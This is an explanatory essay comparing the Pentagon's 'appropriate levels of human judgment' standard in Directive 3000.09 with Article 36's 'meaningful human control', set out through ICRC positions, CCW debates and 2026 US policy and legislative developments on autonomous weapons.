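# Appropriate human judgment and meaningful human control in autonomous weapons policy

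## What an autonomous weapon is and where a person decides

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It may strike something that the person who activated it never saw, minutes or hours later. Governments have argued for more than a decade over what that person authorized. The US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) has called since 2012 for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while many other states, along with campaigners at the United Nations, have called for "meaningful human control". Comparing the two phrases requires knowing how these weapons find their targets and when a person can still make decisions.

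The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) how an autonomous weapon works. Its sensors pick up heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or an electromagnetic signal. The weapon compares the reading with a target profile, a general description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and applies force when the two match. Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the ICRC, writes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*: "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user." The user chooses the target profile and where to release the weapon, but not the specific target.

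Autonomous weapons don't require artificial intelligence. A landmine set off by a certain weight fits the description, and the ICRC calls such mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions for engaging targets was the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on sound. Armed forces today use autonomous weapons mostly against incoming missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always under the watch of an operator who can step in. The ICRC worries that these limits are loosening as militaries bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

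### Who selects the target

Countries have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon has its own definitions, which classify weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets rather than by how sophisticated the weapon is.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that sets US policy, defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The usual example is the fire-and-forget missile, which steers itself toward an enemy aircraft after a pilot has selected the aircraft and launched the missile. A semi-autonomous system may also find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she has selected and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses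 the targets.

An autonomous weapon system selects the specific target it attacks. An anti-radar loitering munition, for example, circles over an area until its sensors detect a radar, then dives at it. The person who launched it chose the area and the kind of target but did not know which radar it would attack.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but someone watches it and can break off an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Many warships carry a supervised weapon called a close-in weapon system, which fires at missiles in the last seconds of their approach. The Pentagon counts supervised weapons as a subclass of autonomous ones because they can fire without further input once activated.

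Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets and autonomous if the operator only describes them. An operator can select a specific target group, meaning a discrete set of things such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not qualify. An operator who marks the six tanks at a river crossing has therefore selected targets, and her weapon is semi-autonomous. If she instead sends the weapon after any tank of that model, it is autonomous, even if the same six tanks are the only ones for miles. Some missiles are harder to classify because they lock on to a target only after launch, so the operator has to predict what the seeker will have in view when it switches on. The Pentagon still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the chosen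 targets in view.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much writing on the subject uses different terms, based on the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories. A human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, where the cycle stops and waits for a person; "on the loop" of a supervised one, where it runs unless a person stops it; and "out of the loop" of an unsupervised one, where it runs without a person's intervention.

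The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" don't describe what the person knows. Someone in the loop may approve a target that she knows only as a set of coordinates and a tag on a screen. Someone on the loop can prevent a bad strike only if he can see what the weapon has selected and has time to react, and some weapons may be too fast for that. An officer out of the loop might send a radar-hunting munition for twenty minutes over a stretch of sea that patrols have just searched, to find a type of radar that no civilian vessel carries. He does not know which ship it will hit, but he may foresee the consequences better than either of the others. A soldier who buries a mine that stays live for ten years is also out of the loop, and he knows almost nothing about who will step on it.

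### The points at which a person can decide

Engineers and officials make the first decisions, during design and testing. They write the target profile, choose the sensors and decide what the weapon does when it reaches its limits. The Department of Defense requires tests under realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. It also wants a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, the weapon should break off or get further input from the operator. Lawyers also review the weapon at this stage. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances, and in the ICRC's view they must review it again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. However well they know the weapon, all these people decide without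 knowing the circumstances in which someone will use it.

Rules of engagement further limit how a weapon may be used. They are commanders' orders on when, where and against whom their subordinates may use force, and they can bar a weapon from a city or restrict its use to officers of a certain rank.

Activation is when a particular commander or operator turns the weapon on, relying on a particular map and the latest reports. For an autonomous weapon, this is the last decision that anyone has to make. Lawyers disagree about whether the "attack" begins here or only when something triggers the weapon, and about whether a weapon that strikes eight times has carried out one attack or eight. The ICRC argues that every engagement of a person or object is a separate attack and that each begins at activation, since nobody can make the legal assessment any later. It points to the treaty rules on mines,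 several of which apply as soon as a soldier lays one. On that reading, the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and time it is active, and must allow for any change that a person could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons differ in how targets are selected. An operator selects the target for a semi-autonomous weapon, while an autonomous weapon selects one by matching sensor data to a target profile. The decision to strike is separate from target selection, though people often confuse the two. An operator can select a target and leave the weapon to time the shot, and a bus may drive up between the selection and the strike.

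After that, a person can only abort. A supervising operator can do this if they have noticed the problem and can still reach the weapon. Otherwise, only a mechanism that the designers built in, such as one that destroys or disables the weapon, can stop it. The ICRC wants such a mechanism in every autonomous weapon that its user cannot monitor and deactivate.

### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, puts three main duties on anyone who attacks. One of them, distinction, requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and never to aim at civilians or at soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A person's status can change within seconds. According to *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon tells its forces to presume that the law protects a person or object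 unless the available information indicates a military target.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must weigh the harm against the advantage beforehand, and both depend on where and when the strike lands.

Attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians by verifying the target, choosing the weapon and method that will do least harm, and giving warning where circumstances permit. They must also do what they can to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The ICRC therefore holds that instructions issued in advance are not enough by themselves.

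The law places these duties on people partly because, as the ICRC observes, states and armed groups are abstractions that can obey a rule only through human beings who decide and act. Some rules explicitly name "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a person can answer for a wrong decision afterwards. The judgment required can also depend on someone's purpose. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them for himself keeps his protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he takes part in the fighting. The two may look identical to a sensor. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical steps in an attack, but a person has to determine whether the attack is lawful and whether those steps are good enough for it.

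There is disagreement about how far the weapons themselves prevent compliance with the principle of distinction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) examines the claim that the technical character of autonomous weapons makes them unable to satisfy the principle, however sound their users' judgment. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification and engagement can help forces hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Two examples from the ICRC suggest that much depends on the target. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon built to recognise an enemy submarine's sonar signature, shape and course, but a weapon built to recognise utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well strike a similar truck full of fleeing civilians.

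### How the CCW decides

States discuss these questions mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The United Nations lists 128 parties to it. The convention is a framework, and five protocols contain the bans and restrictions on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any party may propose another protocol. A Group of Governmental Experts has examined autonomous weapons since 2017, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

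The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, which means that no state formally objects, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. A state may let a text pass and put its reservations on record, so consensus does not require unanimity. The practice keeps militarily powerful states in the negotiations but slows progress, and it helped push the campaigns against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions into negotiations elsewhere. Under this rule, objections to a single word can change a text. At the review conference in November 2026, some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

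### Per-action approval and prior authorization

A person can give a machine permission in two ways. Per-action approval means that someone says yes or no to each action just before it happens. Prior authorization means that someone permits a described range of actions before the machine acts. The limits of that range are called the scope of delegation, and they cover the purpose, the kind of target or action, the place, the time and the number.

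Suppose an air force wants to destroy the radars around an enemy airfield. With per-action approval, an operator looks at each radar the sensors find and orders or refuses a strike on it. With prior authorization, a commander permits up to four munitions to strike any radar that fits a given profile, within ten kilometres of the airfield, during the next half hour. The operator needs a working link, some time, and enough information about each radar to judge whether to strike it. The commander needs none of these at the moment of the strike, but at launch he has to foresee everything in that area that might fit the profile during that half hour. He has more to foresee if the area is wider or the period is longer.

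Opinions differ on whether foresight of this kind can replace a decision at the time of use. *Operationalising human control*, a commentary on the website Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control in use, and that militaries may have to design and use autonomous weapons at human speed. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It would allow others to be used against objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, under effective supervision and within limits on duration, area and scale. It therefore accepts prior authorization for some strikes.

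Many weapons mix the two. The close-in gun on a warship fires under prior authorization, subject to a veto. An officer who does not press the stop button lets that authorization stand, but he has not approved firing at the particular missile coming in. The operator of a missile that locks on after launch does approve a particular target, but she does so expecting the seeker to find that target and no other.

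## The Pentagon's directive on appropriate levels of human judgment

The Pentagon adopted the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and kept it when it reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, describes the reissue as the first major update of the policy (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 (SOFREP, *DoD on Killer AI Robots*) and gained a flow chart, a set of ethical principles for AI and a standing working group, but its central requirement stayed the same. It is an internal order to the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. Congress never voted on it, and the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it.

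The directive applies to a weapon from its design to its use in the field, and to non-lethal force as well as lethal. It leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and mines, which are the oldest weapons that the ICRC counts as autonomous. It also leaves out autonomous systems that are not weapons, which would seem to exclude decision-support systems, meaning software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. This gap matters because many errors start before anyone fires. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A weapon can hit the building its operator selected, as the directive requires, even if that building is on the target list by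 mistake.

### The core sentence and the tests behind it

Under the directive's core sentence, the design of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This duty falls on the people who design and buy the weapons. Other provisions address whether anyone exercises that judgment in a particular attack. People who authorize, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The services must certify that operators are trained to do so.

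Testing should give the Pentagon confidence that a weapon meets these requirements before it reaches the troops. Engineers check the hardware and software against the requirements, then run the weapon in realistic trials and look for unanticipated behaviour. If it contains AI, they must also confirm that they can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. After the first operational trials, any software change calls for tests that the critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's test director can also order further trials of any new operating state, or of the whole weapon if a change alters how it moves between states. The service that owns the weapon must keep watching for changes in its design or surroundings that make earlier test results unreliable.

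Under the directive's rule on time and area, a prior authorization covers only the period and place that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within those limits must terminate it or get further input. The directive sets no maximum time or distance, so the limits can be tight or loose. A munition sent over one bay for twenty minutes must stop or get further input if it drifts past them. If a commander sends the same munition along a whole coast for a day, it could stay within its limits and still encounter many things the commander had not foreseen. The law of war may well forbid the second mission, but the rule on time and area does not. A weapon that has lost its link to jamming cannot get further input, so it can only terminate the engagement.

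The Pentagon accepts that weapons will sometimes fail. Its definition of failure includes human error, badly designed interfaces, jamming, spoofing and decoys, as well as broken parts. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Designers do not have to achieve the lowest possible risk, because that would mean never firing the weapon.

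The 2012 directive defined an unintended engagement by what "human operators" had intended, in the wording quoted by FAS's *Weapons Autonomy*. The 2023 definition refers instead to "commanders or operators". Adding commanders suits weapons for which the decisive choice is made well above the operator's level. Although the new definition drops the word "human", software still cannot count as an operator, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

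### Who must sign, and when

Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means any operational use, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling its weapon a prototype.

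At the first review the officials have only a design and plans. They verify that the design would let people exercise appropriate judgment, given how the service expects to plan and conduct attacks, that the weapon can stay within limits on time and area, and that its logic for selecting targets accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. They also look at safeguards against tampering and hacking, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second review the service must have demonstrated that the interface, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgment, tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A full legal review must also be complete. A working group drawn from the policy, legal, testing, AI and acquisition offices and the Joint Staff supports the three signatories.

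An approval covers one weapon for one range of uses. If a service substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or expects substantially different enemy countermeasures, it must go through both reviews again. How often a weapon that uses machine learning needs new reviews depends heavily on what "substantially" means, because engineers may retrain it often and each retraining alters the algorithm a little. A service that is unsure whether it needs a review can ask the working group, but the directive does not require it to.

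Four categories of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

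The second category covers the close-in gun on a warship and Patriot missile batteries that guard a base under a crew's watch. In each of the last three categories, the target must be materiel, meaning equipment. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs the three signatures unless an official obtains a waiver. Exempt weapons must still satisfy the core sentence and go through testing, and a combatant commander needs specific approval to use one outside its category.

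In cases of urgent military need, any of the under secretaries involved or the Vice Chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need, set an end date for a waiver or require the department to tell anyone outside it about one. The core sentence, the testing duties and the services' own duty to carry out legal reviews still apply under a waiver, because they are in parts of the directive that the waiver clause does not cover.

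### What the United States means by "appropriate"

The directive's glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". The United States gave its fullest explanation in a working paper on human-machine interaction that it submitted to the CCW expert group in August 2018. The paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the setting. It can also vary between functions of the same weapon, since computers do some of them better than people. For example, a crew defending a ship in open water against a missile ten seconds away can reasonably leave the choice of target to the gun, but few officers would leave it to a munition circling over a market town.

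The paper also distinguished judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator who controls every part of a weapon exercises little or no judgment if she reflexively approves each strike the machine recommends. A commander who sets tight limits on a radar-hunting munition before launch exercises a good deal of judgment, although he cannot steer it afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy likewise requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require manual control. This is also why the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control".

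The example of the reflexive operator shows that a person can approve each action without exercising judgment. But a commander can also sign a launch order by reflex, so the example does not show that prior authorization involves any more judgment. To tell good authorizations from bad ones, officials need to know what the commander must understand and how tightly he must limit the weapon, and the word "appropriate" does not specify either.

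### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons and does not prohibit them. It also does not require a human in the loop, and the word "loop" does not appear in its text.

Pentagon officials have nonetheless described the directive as requiring a human in the loop. One told NOTUS in June 2026 that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may accurately describe what American forces have done so far, but the directive does not require it. The department could end the practice without changing the directive.

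The policy would exclude little in advance, as an attack in Ukraine shows. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio link flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and chose its own target, most likely propane tanks of a kind its developers had trained it to recognise. It missed and hit an apartment building, killing three people, according to a New York Times investigation recounted in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. An American weapon of the same design would need both senior reviews, because nobody would supervise it. The reviewers would have to examine its accuracy, the risk to people near its targets and its ability to stop on its own. They might well refuse it, but the directive would not oblige them to do so merely because no person had selected the tanks.

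### Whether the review gives the word content

Human Rights Watch and other critics object that the standard constrains very little because "appropriate" is undefined. If the directive sets no minimum level of human judgment, officials can call any level appropriate. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), published in the Arms Control Association's magazine, makes the narrower point that the requirement of appropriate judgment has lacked a clear definition.

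Defenders of the directive reply that the review process gives "appropriate levels of human judgment" its meaning. Senior officials have to examine each weapon's sensors, targets, interface and crew training, and decide whether people will have enough say over what it does. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies. He trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. A fixed definition could also fit some situations badly. If a person had to approve every shot, a warship could not defend itself against a missile seconds away, but a rule loose enough to allow that defense would be far too loose for weapons used in a city.

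The reply is partly right. An engineer can test several items on the reviewers' list, such as whether the weapon stops at the edge of its area. But the item on human judgment only repeats the directive's core sentence. It requires reviewers to verify that the weapon allows "appropriate levels" of judgment without explaining what levels are appropriate, so they must decide in each case. Courts define vague words like "reasonable" in much the same way, one decision at a time, but they publish their decisions, so later judges and litigants can see how the word was applied.

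The Pentagon publishes almost nothing about its reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials appeared to follow an unwritten rule against discussing which weapons had been, were being or would be reviewed. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming". Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how often officials have rejected a weapon, what changes they have demanded or whether a Deputy Secretary has ever granted a waiver.

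Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because an enemy who knew how a weapon selects its targets could learn to fool it. A yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal much less, as would a general description of what made a weapon fail. The review may well give "appropriate" a meaning inside the Pentagon, but without either disclosure, nobody outside can check what that meaning is or whether it has become less strict.

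### The attempt to rewrite the policy in 2026

In April 2026 the military approved, without public disclosure, a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure by which American forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and reported on it in June, in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and foresees a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not provide.

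The chapter is a forecast and does not authorize any weapon. It also does not conflict with the directive, because the policy has for years included a category for weapons that start an engagement while a person monitors them, called operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The chapter is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's public assurances. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

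President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June. Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that, to keep up with AI. The update must respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That policy also requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it keeps commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. The memorandum never mentions human judgment, and it refers to "appropriate human oversight" only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which covers stepping in once something has started to go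 wrong but not a commander's decision whether to launch at all.

The order gave little indication of what should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a limited update because people still cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the Secretary of Defense that a hasty revision could compress testing or curtail human judgment, leading to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He was as concerned about American power as about humanitarian harm. After an accident in an allied country, the United States could lose its bases there or its right to fly over that country, so an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing one. He asked for answers by 26 June, including on the mistakes that decision-support systems might make, which the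 directive does not address. He had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS that month.

The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no updated directive had come to public notice by 2 December. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since it could have signed an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. In October, Hindustan Times still described American policy using the existing directive's definition. The last published version of the core sentence dates from January 2023, and it is not known whether an unpublished update has changed it.

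Congress has been considering whether to put the standard into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would oblige the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", as Liang reports. The directive requires only that weapons be designed to allow such judgment, so the Senate text would add a duty to ensure that people exercise it. The text would also require that weapons and their use enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". This phrase echoes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

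Like the directive, the bill does not define "appropriate", but it comes closer to listing what the word involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control if something failed. The weapon would have to give them adequate data and record the data and logic it used to select targets. Read strictly, the supervision requirement would rule out some weapons that officials can approve under the directive, including any that keep flying on their own after losing their link to operators. The bill would also write the senior review into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so its drafters evidently saw the safeguards as a condition for expansion. The safeguards depend partly on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget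 the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

These provisions may not be in the final bill. The House committee's version requires the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves most of the detail to the department. Negotiators were still working on a final bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared. If they drop the Senate language, its sponsors will soon have another chance. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed, who introduced the bill on which the Senate committee based its text, is in line to chair that committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

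The Pentagon is also building an organisation to field these weapons in much larger numbers. On 30 September Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January for giving the president a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires legislation, while the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), says that the president can create one under existing law but may need Congress to grant the budget and buying powers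 Hegseth wants.

Directive 3000.09 currently makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing weapons, testing them and submitting them for review. An update would have to assign the same duties to a new command that bought its own drones. The command's approved mission is to build unmanned capabilities rapidly and at scale. The more types of drone it fields, and the more often engineers change their software, the more cases will reach the three officials who must decide whether each weapon leaves enough room for human judgment.

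## Article 36's proposal of meaningful human control over individual attacks

Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, proposed the main rival to the Pentagon's standard. In March 2012, eight months before the Pentagon issued its directive, the group called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy, made the ban part of a wider demand that international law oblige states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

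Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memo for CCW delegates, describes two cases that no government was likely to defend. In one, a weapon moves freely and kills people without reporting back to anyone. In the other, a person presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. She is in the loop, and the weapon cannot fire without her, but she doesn't know what she is shooting at. Article 36 concluded that states should work out what control has to include. The United States later used a similar example, an operator who approves every strike by reflex, to argue for judgment over control.

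Article 36 began with weapons already in service, such as the SMArt 155, a sensor-fused shell. The shell flies to a chosen area, searches it for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and attacks the first object that matches. The commander chooses the search area shortly before firing, but not the particular vehicle, and the shell is active only briefly. If the area is small and fixed, she should be able to find out what else is in it, such as a tractor or a school bus, which also give off engine heat. Article 36 feared that states would accept claims about better sensors and programming and let weapons search ever wider areas for longer, and it wanted tight limits whatever the technology could do.

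### The four elements of 2016

Critics complained that nobody had defined "meaningful". In a background paper for the CCW's April 2016 meeting, Article 36 replied that the word only marks a threshold that states still have to set, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until they did. It preferred "meaningful" partly because the word is general, while "appropriate" depends on context. The United States likes "appropriate" because it depends on context. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, draws attention to the noun as well, describing "judgment" as more passive than "control".

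The 2016 paper names four elements of control, all of which a weapon and its users must satisfy to a sufficient degree.

The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. Predictability would seem to exclude a weapon that keeps learning in the field and may start attacking things nobody has tested it on. Reliability concerns how a weapon fails as well as how often, so a munition that dives at the nearest building when it loses its sensor would not be reliable, even if this rarely happened. Transparency means that users can understand how the weapon works. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which Heather Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36 for the same meeting, adds that designers should have a practical user in mind, not an ideal one in a laboratory.

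The user also needs accurate information about the outcome she wants, the weapon and the place where it will operate. She must know everything the target profile will match, including things she does not want to hit, and how widely the warhead's effects will spread. This requirement rules out firing even a well-tested weapon into a district she knows little about. Article 36 infers that more area and more time always mean less control when the surroundings are equally complex. However, a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a much smaller area of land.

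Human judgment must be timely, meaning that a person has to activate the weapon while her information is still current. An officer could not, for example, rely on a week-old survey of a moving front. If the weapon will operate for long, someone may also need to be able to stop it. Roff and Moyes interpret this requirement loosely. They write that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process may intervene instead of a person. An automatic cut-off could therefore count towards human control even when no human could react in time.

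Finally, accountability must reach the commander who launched the attack and also the people who built the weapon and supplied the information, so that they cannot each blame the next. Roff has suggested treating advanced autonomous weapons in the near term like the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train or look after the animal properly can be held accountable for dereliction of duty.

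Article 36 set no threshold for any element. A drafter can use the list to decide what to ask about a weapon, but states would still have to agree on which answers are good enough.

### Why the unit is the attack

Article 36 took the concept of an attack from the law of armed conflict, which requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. Additional Protocol I also requires each attack to have a specific objective that offers a military advantage at the time. Article 36 therefore argues that a person must make a legal judgment about each attack. A machine may carry out steps that the person foresaw, but it may not begin another attack until a person has judged that one too. The argument applies however well the machine performs, because even software that could tell tanks from buses perfectly would not be a person with legal duties.

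How much this rule restricts armies depends on how much fighting counts as one attack. Article 36, unlike the ICRC, accepts that an attack may include several strikes on several objects. If an army can call a week's fighting across a province one attack, a general can satisfy the rule by approving it all once. The operation might look lawful as a whole and still contain many unlawful strikes. Article 36 worried that autonomous weapons would encourage armies to define an attack this broadly. It doubted that national weapon reviews would stop them, because the reviewers would be using the same broad definition.

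Roff and Moyes therefore require the judgment at the tactical level, where commanders direct particular fights, and not only at the operational level, which concerns campaigns, or the strategic level above it. But they concede that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends and another begins. Article 36 gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. A single authorization to strike them all seems reasonable if they are in a bounded area that the commander knows. As the vehicles spread out, she understands less about what is around each of them, and at some point she can no longer make a reasonable legal assessment. Article 36 admits that neither existing law nor its own four elements determine where that point is.

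Others soon began using the phrase without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR noted in 2014 that some people took it to mean control over weapon systems, or over the functions of selecting and attacking targets. A government could claim control over a weapon system because it was well designed and tested, whereas control over target selection suggests that an operator picks each target. Control over individual attacks requires someone to judge each use of the weapon, but may let that person describe the targets without picking them. At the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article published by the Australian Army's research centre.

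### Attempts to define "meaningful"

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) drew three conditions for meaningful human control from advocates' statements and the way armed forces use weapons today. Operators must make a conscious, informed decision to use the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must give them effective control over its use. In an article for Just Security, a law and policy site, they wrote that a definition should address three fears: that nobody would be accountable, that people would offload moral responsibility for killing, and that weapons would run out of control.

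These conditions exclude an operator who presses the fire button knowing nothing, and any weapon that hasn't been properly tested. They set no separate limit on area or time. They also look much like the Pentagon's directive, which both men worked on, so a government that already follows it could probably accept this version of meaningful human control without changing much. A month later, CNAS (2015) told delegates that it was taking no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

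Scharre stayed close to existing practice because large numbers of uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the CCW, a problem UNIDIR records him pointing out in 2014. Article 36 had already asked states to explain in detail how they control the weapons they own. It argued that states that can't do this have no basis for assurances about future weapons.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that are more abstract in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander wants to destroy enemy tanks but spare crews who surrender, a munition that reacts only to engine heat does not track her reasons, because it will hit a tank flying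 a white flag. The system can include people as well as machines, so an operator who watches the tanks and can call off the munition may provide the response to surrender that the sensor cannot.

Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. An engineer might know that a munition mistakes lorries for missile launchers at dusk but consider its use somebody else's business, while the officer who launches it at dusk accepts responsibility but does not know about the fault. Tracing then fails because neither of them both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. Article 36 calls for a person to judge each attack while her information is fresh. Tracking and tracing do not require that, and good design could satisfy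 much of both conditions months before anyone fires.

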